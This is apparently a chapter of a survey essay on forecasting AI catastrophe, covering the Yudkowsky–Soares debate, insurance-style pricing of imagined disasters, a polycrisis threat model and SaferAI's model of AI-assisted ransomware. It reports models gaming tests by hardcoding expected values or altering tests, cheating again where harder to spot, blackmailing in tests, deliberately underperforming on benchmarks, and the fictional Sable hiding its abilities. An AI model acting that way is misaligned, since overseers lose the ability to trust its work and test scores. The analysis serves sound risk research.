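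Barnett and colleagues' last complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares count AI misbehaviour as confirmation of their theory. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page of the supplement, lists six examples, including models that resorted to blackmail in tests and the "MechaHitler" episode. Yudkowsky and Soares say these fit the theory that AI has alien drives and contradict the theory that making AI nice is easy. Barnett and colleagues answer that the behaviour on the list is distinctly human, since Hitler was a human being. They call the book's theory unfalsifiable because it explains events afterwards and never predicts them.

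Some readers thought this set the wrong standard. One argued that if a person can think of a way for a model to deceive its trainers, a smarter model might think of it too, even if no current model can. That is a good reason to investigate the possibility, but it doesn't show how likely it is. Another reader said that a superintelligence with human drives would also be dangerous, because people have selfish goals. This may be true, but it replaces the claim about alien goals with a different one that needs its own evidence.

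### When an observation supports a story

The two sides cite the same misbehaviour as evidence for opposite conclusions. A likelihood ratio shows which conclusion it favours, if either. The ratio is the probability of an observation if one account is true, divided by its probability if a rival account is true. A ratio above 1 favours the first account, a ratio below 1 favours the rival, and a ratio of 1 favours neither. Multiplying the odds before the observation by the ratio gives the odds after it.

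In the cookie example, suppose one office worker in a million is a poisoner, a poisoner has a 50% chance of bringing in food this week, and anyone else has a 5% chance. A poisoner is then 10 times as likely to bring in food, so the cookies do support the theory of a plot. They raise its probability from one in a million to about one in 100,000, and most people would still eat one. But the example is convincing only because everyone knows that poisoners are rare. The two sides disagree about how rare dangerous goals will be in advanced AI, and nobody knows the answer.

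Cheating on programming tasks is one of the six disputed examples. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that returned the values a test expected instead of solving the problem, and sometimes altered the tests. The table compares three accounts of such a model. It uses invented probabilities and gives each account an equal chance at the start.

| Account | Chance of cheating if true | Probability before | Probability after |
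|---|---|---|---|
| Training easily produces AI that does what people intend | 10% | 33% | 5% |
| Training rewarded passing the tests, and better tests will fix it | 90% | 33% | 47% |
| The model has lasting goals that will become dangerous | 90% | 33% | 47% |

The cheating is 9 times as likely if AI systems have lasting goals as it is if training is easy, so Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it counts against the rival account they chose. But it is equally likely if the cheating is a fixable fault, so it gives no reason to prefer lasting goals to that account. The probability of lasting goals rises from 33% to 47% only because easy training has become less probable. Barnett and colleagues hold something close to the fixable-fault account. They expect more reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted, and expect developers to keep correcting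 it.

A 1998 experiment supports the 90% for a fixable fault. Two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. The program had no long-term goals, which shows that this kind of cheating can happen without them.

Researchers could help separate the last two accounts by checking whether the cheating continues after developers improve the tests. If it stopped, even on unfamiliar tasks, that would favour a fixable fault. If it continued where people were less likely to look, that would favour lasting goals. One user reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet apologised when caught and then cheated again where it was harder to spot. This is only mild evidence for lasting goals, because a model that had learned only to pass tests might do the same.

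S.K. also points to GPT-4o's apparent obsession with spirals, which some Claude models share. This obsession would be surprising if AI had ordinary human drives, so it counts against the account that Barnett and colleagues prefer. However, it is strange but not dangerous, so it supports only the first of the three links.

The story of Sable also suggests a test, because a model that schemed as Sable does would hide its ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If a model openly proved a famous conjecture as soon as it could, that would be some evidence that it wasn't following Sable's strategy, but only weak evidence, because a model with no prospect of escape would have little reason to hide its abilities.

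Likelihood ratios also show how fair the charge of unfalsifiability is. If bad behaviour supports the book's theory, good behaviour must count against it, but not necessarily as much. Suppose a test catches serious misbehaviour 2% of the time in models with dangerous goals and 0.2% of the time in other models. Catching misbehaviour multiplies the odds that a model has dangerous goals by 10, while finding none multiplies them by about 0.98. So Yudkowsky and Soares can treat one bad incident as important and one pleasant conversation as almost irrelevant without contradicting themselves.

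Yudkowsky and Soares can't ignore good behaviour altogether, because a hundred independent passes would cut the odds to about a sixth. They could reply that everyday conversations aren't independent, since the same training makes the model friendly in all of them. That is a good reply for ordinary chat, but it is less convincing for varied tests that give a model a real opportunity to misbehave and a reason to take it.

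### Three questions that remain open

Kraus thinks the book doesn't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

Kraus points out that AI companies trying to align a model can pause training, test the model and make changes, which evolution could not. They might also use AI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this, because they think people can't tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

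In the discussion under *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, an alignment researcher asked what evidence from current AI would change the pessimists' expectations. One person said that almost no failures on safety tests, or a full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a very small language model by today's standards, would make them more hopeful but probably not change their overall view. Critics should become more worried if alignment methods that work on one generation of models keep failing on the next.

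Whether a misaligned AI would win is easier to investigate, at least for current systems. Kraus suggests companies could stop work when a model starts reasoning in a language they can't read, protect their models better against theft, and use cheap AI systems to monitor more capable ones. Laboratories could also tighten their security. Even a superintelligence might need slow physical experiments to invent new weapons.

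The many-routes defence doesn't answer these objections, because several of the obstacles would block many routes at once. Researchers can instruct a model to get past a monitor, then count how often it succeeds. Frequent success would support the book. If the model consistently failed, that would support the book's critics, but only for models of similar capability.

The third question is whether warnings will come before a disaster. Kraus finds it seriously implausible that nobody in the Sable story suspects an AI is behind the cyberattacks or the plague. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through a long middle stage in which it is powerful but beatable, much as Microsoft is hard to control but can't conquer the world. The alignment researcher likewise expects increasingly large failures, so if disaster came, humanity would have had "many shots and missed them all". Other people in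 the discussion replied that a capable AI would hide its intentions until it could win. The researcher thought a model was unlikely to wait for a later model to act.

Developers can look for evidence on this by measuring whether covert behaviour becomes more or less common with each generation of AI systems. A series of accidents that led to lasting repairs would support the book's critics. If people explained each accident away, the outlook would be bad even if the book was wrong that there is only one chance.

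No such series could fully test the last link, because people might not survive the decisive trial. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* accepts this and recommends making the untested step as small as possible. The lack of a full test also limits how confident anyone should be. Kraus recalls that Yudkowsky once told a journalist he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If that figure depends on the three shared links, each needs a probability of about 99.8% on average, given the ones before it, and the evidence so far doesn't support that.

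The case for stopping needs much less certainty. S.K. argues that nobody should build a superintelligence with a 20% chance of committing genocide, even if the other 80% led to utopia.

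## Invented catastrophes priced by insurers

The earlier cases raised the worry that people can write scenarios faster than anyone can check them, but Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, worry more about the scenarios nobody has written. Analysts can't yet list the harms advanced AI could cause, so they can't assign probabilities to them. By contrast, a drug regulator may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and roughly what it costs. People also tend to assume that nothing will be worse than the worst event on record, which the essayist Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet.

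The four authors, all at Harvard University, propose that some people should invent AI catastrophes routinely and that insurance specialists should then price them.

### A car bomb in Atlanta

The US government already runs part of this exercise for terrorism. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and insurers then began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. In 2002 Congress passed a law that requires them to offer terrorism cover and promises federal help with very large losses. Insurers normally predict losses from past claims, but the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) explains that there have been too few terrorism losses to do this. Every year since 2017, Treasury has therefore described an invented attack and asked insurers what it would cost them. The scenario changes each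 year, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive material from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on Tuesday 19 September 2023. Treasury specified the wind and the neighbourhoods downwind, so an insurer could look up which buildings it covered there and how many insured employees would be at work.

The 2025 scenario, set in Newark, New Jersey, had estimated losses of about $1.5 billion. For 2026, Treasury imagined a combined physical and cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, with estimated losses of about $14.6 billion. The cyber losses were about eight times the cost of the damaged property and injured workers. The government's share, which it would later recover through surcharges on policyholders, rose from about $0.3 billion in the first scenario to $4.8 billion in the second. These estimates help a government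 plan how to pay for such an attack, however unlikely the attack is.

Under the U.S. Treasury's *2026 TRIP Data Call Instructions* (2026), insurers report the total projected loss from an invented event and divide it into six parts, according to whether policyholders, insurers, reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) or the government would pay. They don't have to say how likely the event is. The programme is therefore a precedent for estimating the event's cost, but Carpenter and colleagues also want its probability, which is harder to estimate.

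### One round of speculation

Their procedure has six steps:

1. An agency, such as a government office, an insurer or a non-profit organisation, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
2. Separate underwriters, whose job is to judge and price risks, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters revise their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
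4. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and real events into a single figure for decision-makers.
5. It publishes the story and the estimates.
6. It writes a new story, and the cycle repeats for as long as another round seems worth its cost.

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that "God alone knows". In each round, someone imagines one from the third group, so it moves to the second. Some imagined catastrophes may later happen and move to the first, but none moves back, because the model assumes that nobody forgets anything.

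They represent each story as a directed graph without cycles, in which points are events and arrows lead from earlier events to later ones. The writer labels each arrow with an actor (a person, a machine or nature) and an action. In the power-cut scenario, one arrow might run from the theft of a password to the intrusion, with the gang as the actor. Drawing an arrow records the claim that one event leads to another but doesn't test it.

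The total loss up to time *t* is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the cost of one of them. In the simplest version, catastrophes arrive at random at a constant average rate, and the costs don't depend on one another. The expected loss per year is then the average number of catastrophes per year multiplied by their average cost.

Carpenter and colleagues note that criminals could learn from published stories, and that a misaligned AI might use them to avoid the plans people had prepared for and choose one nobody had imagined. They suggest keeping some stories private, although that would make them harder to share and combine.

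### How a price can raise or lower alarm

Suppose small power cuts happen once every two years and cost $200 million each, so the known expected loss is $100 million a year. A writer imagines a regional blackout costing $50 billion, and underwriters give it a 0.2% chance each year. That adds $100 million a year (0.002 × $50 billion), for a total of $200 million.

If an analyst who skipped the exercise had a 25% chance of thinking of the blackout anyway, they would count only $25 million of the imagined risk on average, for a total of $125 million. Someone badly frightened by the story might give the blackout a 5% chance, which makes the total $2.6 billion. Using the underwriters' price would therefore raise the first estimate and lower the second.

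This could matter a great deal if a regulator would halt a technology once its expected losses passed a threshold, such as $1 billion a year. The regulator would call a halt if it relied on the frightened reader's estimate, but not if it relied on the underwriters'. But if the underwriters were just as frightened, the exercise would cause a false alarm that the regulator would have avoided by having no estimate at all. Carpenter and colleagues think this is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute a bad one.

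They conclude that speculating improves the estimate of risk, but that result depends heavily on their assumptions. They measure the error of an analyst who skips the exercise against the estimate the exercise produces, and they assume that this analyst can't do better. They also assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, though they admit that without a real catastrophe there is "no reality check".

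If the true chance of the blackout were 0.02%, the true total would be $110 million a year. The underwriters' estimate would be off by $90 million, while the analyst who skipped the exercise would be off by only $15 million. Carpenter and colleagues write that even biased speculation is better than none if it keeps producing new scenarios. It certainly helps people find more risks, but this example shows it can also make their estimates of those risks less accurate.

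### Why the writers shouldn't set the odds

Carpenter and colleagues want the underwriters to be independent so that they can read a story sceptically and decide that it would almost never happen. This is sensible, because a writer who has spent weeks making a plot coherent is badly placed to judge how likely it is. Their argument also requires underwriters to estimate frequency more accurately as the imagined disaster gets larger. They assume this and say only that it would depend on the underwriters' experience, expertise and capacity.

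Underwriters can be swayed by a scenario's detail even when they are independent of whoever wrote it. Tversky and Kahneman tested professional forecasters who hadn't written the events they judged, and added detail still raised their probability estimates. An underwriter who receives one detailed scenario at a time is in much the same position.

In the model, a more detailed story makes the underwriters' estimates less scattered without raising or lowering their average. If detail also inflates the estimates, underwriters could agree closely on a figure that is much too high.

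Detail is still useful. An insurer needs to know the street corner and the wind direction to calculate the damage from a bomb in a city. Causal detail also shows where someone could have prevented the disaster. Carpenter and colleagues look for stories with a pivotal step, at which a different action would have avoided the loss. If the blackout happens because staff dismiss an alarm, the electricity company can change how it handles alarms without knowing the probability of the whole story.

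Both reasons concern the cost of a disaster or its prevention, so one solution is to divide the work further. One group could estimate losses from the full story, and another could estimate the probability of a broader event, such as any cyberattack that blacks out a region. By the extension rule, the second group's estimate would be an upper limit on the probability of the detailed story.

The second group would be needed anyway, because the exact story has almost no chance of happening. Suppose an attack like the one in Atlanta has a 0.2% chance of happening somewhere in the United States in a given year, and is equally likely at any of 100 sites and on any day. The chance that it happens at a given site on a given day is about one in 18 million. An underwriter therefore has to price a class of similar attacks, and someone has to decide which attacks belong to it. Carpenter and colleagues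 ask which details of a narrative matter for estimating its frequency and severity, but do not answer the question.

### Estimating without past losses

Underwriters judge ordinary risks well largely because they can keep checking their estimates against claims. A motor insurer that charges too little finds out within a year or two. It would take decades to learn whether 0.2% was the right figure for a regional blackout, so the underwriters' scepticism could be as badly calibrated as the writer's fear.

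Insurers can estimate the cost of the Ashburn attack because they know what they insure and where. For cyberattacks, the U.S. Treasury also uses software that runs thousands of simulations to estimate how often losses of a given size should occur, though the estimates depend on the software's assumptions. A later case covers a simulation of this kind.

Market prices are a poorer guide to how likely an attack is. Insurers evidently do price terrorism risk, since they earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025 (not counting insurers that companies set up to cover themselves). But their prices allow for federal help, and some policies include terrorism cover at no extra charge, even though the insurers presumably don't think the probability is zero.

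The best evidence is probably about single links. An underwriter could multiply the figures from security tests and incident records and guess only the remaining links, such as whether a gang would want to cause a blackout. The procedure would be much more informative if the agency also published the status of every arrow in the graph, so readers could see which parts of a price were guesses.

Human extinction is also hard to price, because the model requires a finite average loss and there is no agreed price for everyone's death. If an analyst treated the loss as infinite, any probability of extinction above zero would outweigh every benefit of AI. Carpenter and colleagues reject making decisions this way and say that a terrible imagined outcome shouldn't automatically lead to the strictest regulation.

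"Dark Speculation" proposes that underwriters price invented catastrophes, and it says the best way to find out whether this is useful is to try it. A fair first trial would use events common enough to check the underwriters' estimates against, such as ransomware attacks on hospitals. Underwriters who did well on those would deserve some trust on rarer events, though Carlsmith's doubts about the superforecasters would apply to them too.

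### Polycrisis

Some scenarios are hard to price one at a time because the danger comes from several harms together. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes one. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world in the coming decades, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has insatiable goals. The threat model then makes three claims:

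- AI causes several kinds of harm. Bales discusses cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power.
- These harms interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The combined damage causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Bales's second and most distinctive claim is that some harms would weaken society's ability to deal with the others. Bales suggests four ways this could happen. Inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies could use up money and attention. Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and lose interest in stopping it. Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what was wrong.

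Bales sees three ways this could lead to catastrophe. A few people or states could gain lasting control, society could gradually hand its decisions to AI systems that serve it badly, or AI could seize power from institutions too weak to resist.

These parts can be recombined, like those of the map of AI futures. Choosing one harm that weakens society, one of the four ways it does so, a second harm that becomes worse, and one of the three routes gives 7 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 504 stories. Bales acknowledges that the list of harms could be divided more finely, for instance by counting disinformation on different days as separate harms, and chooses divisions that seem natural and useful.

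Some of the links have much more support than others. When Bales finished the paper in February 2025, language models' hacking skills were still rudimentary, but Claude Mythos Preview has since shown much stronger ones. People have also observed one emergency leaving too little capacity for others, though AI was not the cause. During the Covid pandemic, British hospitals had little spare capacity at peak times. The last step, from a weakened society to the permanent loss of humanity's potential, is supported only by argument.

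Bales claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to deserve more study, and says the paper hasn't shown catastrophe to be more likely than not. Bales compares the work to NASA's planning for a space mission, in which engineers examine failures they don't expect to happen. For the same reason, the paper mostly sets aside benefits and helpful interactions, though Bales mentions in a note that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation, which would reduce the other harms. This is a reasonable way to explore a danger, but it doesn't produce a forecast. As with the four futures drawn from the map, a funder can't use plausibility alone to decide which of the 504 stories to study first.

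The insurers' method could also underestimate the damage from the polycrisis. If two disasters would cost $10 billion each alone but $50 billion together, underwriters who price them separately and add the results will count only $20 billion of damage when both happen. Carpenter and colleagues accept that real risks are often correlated and say their model could be modified to allow for this. They also deliberately leave out slow losses, such as falling wages or declining trust, because their method looks for sudden catastrophes. Several of the harms in Bales's scenario are slow, and the scenario would have to describe how they build up before an underwriter could begin to price them.

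## A quantitative model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to put a price on imagined disasters but say little about how. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, published a detailed method in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe its six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
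2. Divide each one into the number of attackers, how often they try, the steps they must complete and the damage if they succeed.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without useful AI.
4. Choose measurable signs of what AI can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change at a given score.
6. Combine the answers into a range of annual losses.

A companion paper by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies the method to criminals and states that use AI to break into computers. Cyberattacks are a good first subject because they happen every day, unlike most of the disasters in the earlier cases.

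### From 560 combinations to nine models

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The method paper reports 560 combinations from its example lists but doesn't say how many attackers, targets and attack types make up that total. The scale of attackers has five levels, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and the list of attack types has seven entries. That leaves 16 targets, the same as the number of critical infrastructure sectors on the US government's list.

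Murray and colleagues used four rules to reduce the number. They favoured attacks with a long record, such as ransomware against companies. They dropped unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They also dropped scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, and scenarios that nearly duplicated others. Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the list, and nine scenarios remained. (They aren't strictly a subset of the 560, because the team also merged the targets into four groups and rewrote the attack types.)

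| Attacker | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Invoice fraud by email |
| One to three criminals | Data theft and extortion |
| One to three criminals | Password theft, for sale to other criminals |
| About ten professional criminals | Overloading a company's online services |
| About ten professional criminals | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized company |
| About ten professional criminals | Ransomware against a large company |
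| Highly capable state | Sabotage of a regional electricity company |
| Highly capable state | Sabotage of a very large electricity company |
| One of the most capable states | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer |

Two of the nine scenarios are versions of the power cut. The ransomware and sabotage scenarios come in pairs so the team could see whether AI helps attackers move to bigger targets.

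These rules remove far more than the consistency check on the map of AI futures, which tested only whether two conditions could coexist. People have observed the links in a scenario with a long record. The disadvantage is that the rules favour familiar scenarios. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method could miss an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a new kind of malware, but they expect such new attacks to make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. All five levels of attacker are human, so none of the 560 combinations includes an AI agent acting outside its instructions, like those that broke out of tests in 2026.

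### One model, from attackers to annual loss

SaferAI published its full working for one baseline, ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. Gangs of about ten people break in, copy the company's data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The baseline is the expected loss if AI gives the gangs no useful help:

annual loss = number of gangs × attempts per gang × chance of success × damage per success

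Murray and colleagues estimate the number of gangs by multiplying a series of rough shares. They assume that 700 affiliates (customers of ransomware suppliers) are active worldwide and that about 200 of these are ten-person gangs. They estimate that 40% of those gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of that group both copy and encrypt data, and that 29% of the gangs that do both get in by the route in the scenario. This leaves about nine gangs, which they round to ten, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

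Attempts are harder to count, because gangs don't publish their failures. The team made three estimates: 150 a year from the hours the work takes, 350 from records of past victims, and 400 from the assumption that a gang needs one ransom a month to keep going. They settled on 200. The two higher figures assume that about 10% of attacks succeed, but the model's own steps give 6.4%. At that rate, those two estimates would rise to about 550 and 625.

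Another problem with the estimate from past victims is that most of the records count victims per affiliate, but the team treats these counts as victims per person. Elsewhere in the model, an affiliate can be a whole gang. If that is also true in these records, the estimate falls from 350 attempts per gang to about 35. Court records of two convicted men, who each carried out at least 12 successful attacks over two or three years, fit the higher figure better.

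The table shows the most likely value of each quantity. The last three rows of the columns with AI are calculated from the published values in the same way as the baseline.

| Quantity | No useful AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves nearly all the benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
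| Running their own software there | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining an administrator's powers | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Four easier steps, combined | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Chance that the whole attack succeeds | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Average damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.95 million |
| Annual loss | $102 million | about $250 million | about $560 million |

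In the baseline, ten gangs make 2,000 attempts a year and succeed 128 times. The average damage includes $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for ransom, because about 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. Total damage is about $102 million a year.

In the model, an attack succeeds only if every step works. A gang that encrypts a company's files but fails to copy any data causes no damage in the model, although the company would still have to recover its files. Without the two steps for collecting and removing data, the success rate would be 8.4%. The model makes optional steps required, which is a mild case of what Yudkowsky objects to in arguments with many stages.

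People have observed this whole chain in many real attacks that didn't use AI. Hardly anyone publishes success rates for single steps, so the team had to estimate them. For the second step in the table, its best estimate is 50%, with a range from 20% to 90%. In the terms used for the earlier cases, the links are observed, but only experts' judgment supports the estimates of their strength.

### Turning benchmark scores into attack rates

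SaferAI chose two of 24 benchmarks to estimate what AI adds. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles ranked by how quickly the fastest human team solved them. BountyBench uses real software flaws that people earned rewards for reporting. For each quantity, an expert considers an AI system that can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty and estimates what the quantity would be if gangs had full use of that system.

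SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed a form of expert elicitation called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first worked alone, giving the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop run by superforecasters and estimated again. With ten quantities and five levels of difficulty, each expert made 50 such estimates per round. Because this takes weeks, the experts did it only for the ransomware model in the table.

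The experts agreed much more closely about probabilities than about numbers of gangs, attempts or dollars. Some expected AI to bring in many new gangs. Others replied that technical skill isn't the main barrier, because ransomware suppliers deal only with people they trust, and one supplier had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. One expert seems to have overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third as large. Another gave the same figure for every level of AI.

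One difficulty is that the benchmarks are poor predictors of some quantities. The team used Cybench to predict ransom payments because it includes cryptography puzzles, but they conceded that payments probably have little to do with either benchmark. Payments depend more on a company's ability to pay than on the quality of the encryption.

For the other eight models, SaferAI replaced the human experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which simulated five specialists with different backgrounds. On the ransomware model, where the team could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also sometimes expected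 less help from an AI system that could solve harder tasks than from one that could solve only easier ones. This makes little sense, because the more capable system could solve the easier tasks too.

The simulated experts disagreed less than the human ones, but one language model played all five roles, so their opinions weren't independent. Murray and colleagues also report that the simulated estimates stayed similar when they switched between the two benchmarks. That is evidence that the estimates are consistent, but a biased estimator can be consistent too. A human expert checked all the simulated values for implausible ones, which is a weaker check than asking nine people to produce their own.

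### Simulating the total

SaferAI used Monte Carlo simulation because multiplying best guesses gives a single figure and hides the uncertainty. A computer draws a random value for each quantity from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times.

An example with invented ranges shows why this matters. Suppose the number of gangs is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 40, and their success rate is equally likely to be 2%, 6% or 16%. Each gang makes 200 attempts a year, and each success costs $0.8 million. The middle values give a loss of $96 million a year, but the nine possible combinations give losses from $3.2 million to $1.02 billion, with an average of $218 million. A planner who used only the middle values would underestimate the expected loss by more than half.

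Murray and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations of the ransomware model with the AI of October 2025, using the simulated experts' estimates. The most common annual loss was about $103 million, and 90% of the results fell between $9 million and $1.75 billion. With AI that solves nearly all the benchmark tasks, the most common loss was $196 million and the 90% range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. Models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the second set of figures is probably more relevant now.

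The $103 million and the baseline of $102 million were calculated differently, so their closeness doesn't show that AI made no difference. The baseline comes from simple multiplication, while the $103 million comes from a simulation. In the simulation, the ranges for several steps extend much further below the best guess than above it, so the most common success rate was only 1.6%. Simulating the baseline would probably have lowered it too.

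The AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was for the lone amateur who commits fraud by email. The simulated experts' reasons were sensible, since AI can write personalised messages and research their recipients. However, neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so this increase has the least support from the benchmarks.

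Losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The decrease also comes partly from the shape of their ranges. For quantities such as damage, the simulation uses a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the damage is most likely $1 million, but could be as low as $0.5 million or as high as $10 million. The average is about $2.4 million. Lowering the top of the range to $2 million, with the same best guess, reduces the average to about $1.1 million. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, so the expected loss could fall even if they thought AI made no difference.

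The estimated increases are also sensitive to small errors. In the table, no step gains more than 11 percentage points from the AI of October 2025, yet the success rate for the whole attack rises by nearly two thirds. If the estimators had overstated the success rate with AI by 10% at each of the five steps, the combined overstatement would be 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), almost the entire increase. Murray and colleagues warn readers not to base decisions on the exact numbers.

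They also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders don't respond by using it themselves. Both assumptions push the estimates upwards.

### Broad steps or narrow ones

Dividing an attack into more steps gives analysts questions that are easier to answer and to match with benchmarks. Narrow steps also show defenders where an attack is most likely to fail. But Murray and colleagues point out that experts answering a broad question can draw on everything they know, including attack routes that nobody has listed.

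Suppose attackers of a certain kind get into a network 60% of the time, and an analyst replaces that figure with two independent routes, each with a 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. This estimate is nine points too low because the analyst left out other routes, like the branches missing from the pruned fault trees. Narrow questions can also lead experts to picture different attacks, so that their combined answers describe an attack none of them had in mind.

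As a compromise, SaferAI divides each step until an expert can estimate it, but stops sooner if data exist only for the broader step. The team also leaves out steps that are helpful but unnecessary, and steps whose failure another step already covers. They didn't ask experts how AI would change steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time, so four steps in the table stay the same.

### Quantities that move together

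Any two of the ten quantities that the experts estimated could be correlated, and SaferAI's model accounts for some of these correlations. The experts estimated each step assuming that the previous one had succeeded, and many of their estimates depend on the same benchmark. Each simulation also takes all its values from one expert, which preserves any tendency of that expert to be pessimistic about every quantity. Otherwise, the model treats the quantities as independent.

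Murray and colleagues give the example of the number of attackers and their success rate, which should rise together because easier attacks should attract more gangs. Suppose the small simulation above always pairs 40 gangs with a 16% success rate, 10 with 6%, and 1 with 2%. The average loss then rises from $218 million to $374 million, although each quantity has the same range as before.

A Bayesian network can represent such connections. It is a diagram in which each point is an event or quantity and each arrow shows that one affects the probability of another. SaferAI's model is technically a Bayesian network, but it has few arrows. A fuller version might add a point for the gang's skill, with arrows to every step of the attack.

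Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 80% of the time, while the other half succeed 20% of the time. The average for each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance of completing both. The correct figure is 34%, because most gangs that pass the first step are skilled and so are likely to pass the second. An expert working without a network could correct for this by raising the estimate for the second step to 68%, but people often adjust too little, whereas the network calculates the adjustment automatically.

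Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's approach with a proposal that uses a Bayesian network to set limits on acceptable risk. They see two main advantages in such networks, which make the causal structure explicit and let analysts update the estimates when new test results or incidents arrive. The drawback is that the networks can require many estimates. A yes-or-no event that depends on five others needs 32 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024, which few experts could estimate carefully.

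The models omit a link that could affect all of them at once, and it concerns how AI systems are tested rather than the attack itself. If an AI system does worse on a benchmark than it could, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because it deliberately underperformed, every estimate based on its score will be too low. Murray and colleagues say this possibility would be the dominant source of uncertainty if the models included it.

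### A wider search for hazards

SaferAI starts with known attacks and asks how AI changes them, whereas Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues start with the AI system. According to Jackson and colleagues, assessors using Wisakanto's framework work through the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace possible harms forward from the system and backward from the damage, and consider harm from incompetence as well as from skill. Unlike SaferAI's three lists, this search could identify a scenario in which an AI agent attacks a company without any human attacker.

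The framework then places each harm in a broad band of likelihood and severity instead of calculating a loss in dollars. Murray and colleagues object that it produces a potentially overwhelming number of scenarios, and they prefer to estimate each step separately. Their objection to the number of scenarios is fair, but the broad bands may suit the available evidence better, since the upper end of SaferAI's own range for ransomware with the AI of October 2025 is about 200 times the lower end.

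Analysts could combine the two approaches, using the wide search to find candidates and SaferAI's method to model the few that look most important. They would still need a reason for choosing those few, and they can't get one from history for a kind of attack that has never happened.

### Has anyone checked the model?

Murray and colleagues tested one of the cybersecurity experts who reviewed their baselines. They gave him twelve probabilities, after secretly changing three of them and the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. They conclude that the review process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks.

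A test of one reviewer on three false estimates is weak evidence for that conclusion. A reviewer who notices only half of all false estimates would still catch all three one time in eight. The result also depends on how readily the reviewer objects. Someone who rejected three of the twelve estimates at random would have a 1 in 220 chance of choosing the false ones, while someone who rejected nine at random would have a 38% chance of including all three. Even a perfect score would show only that the reviewer can spot figures that conflict with expert opinion, not that the other nine are correct, because nobody knows the true values.

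The team also compared the baseline with recorded ransom payments. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as the gangs in the model, victims would pay about $600 million a year. The recorded total for 2024 was $813 million. This suggests that the model's overall scale of payments is reasonable, but it doesn't confirm the separate estimates, such as the number of attempts and the success rate, because twice as many attempts at half the success rate would give the same total.

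Nobody has yet tested the effect of AI in the model in the same way. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts, and their paper lists validation among the field's open problems. Murray and Wisakanto, who build such models, co-wrote the paper and share that assessment.

SaferAI hopes to publish predictions before other researchers run controlled trials of AI's help to attackers, and then compare them with the results. Security companies' records could provide another test. In one of the ransomware models, each gang attacks substantially more often once AI can solve nearly all of BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice.

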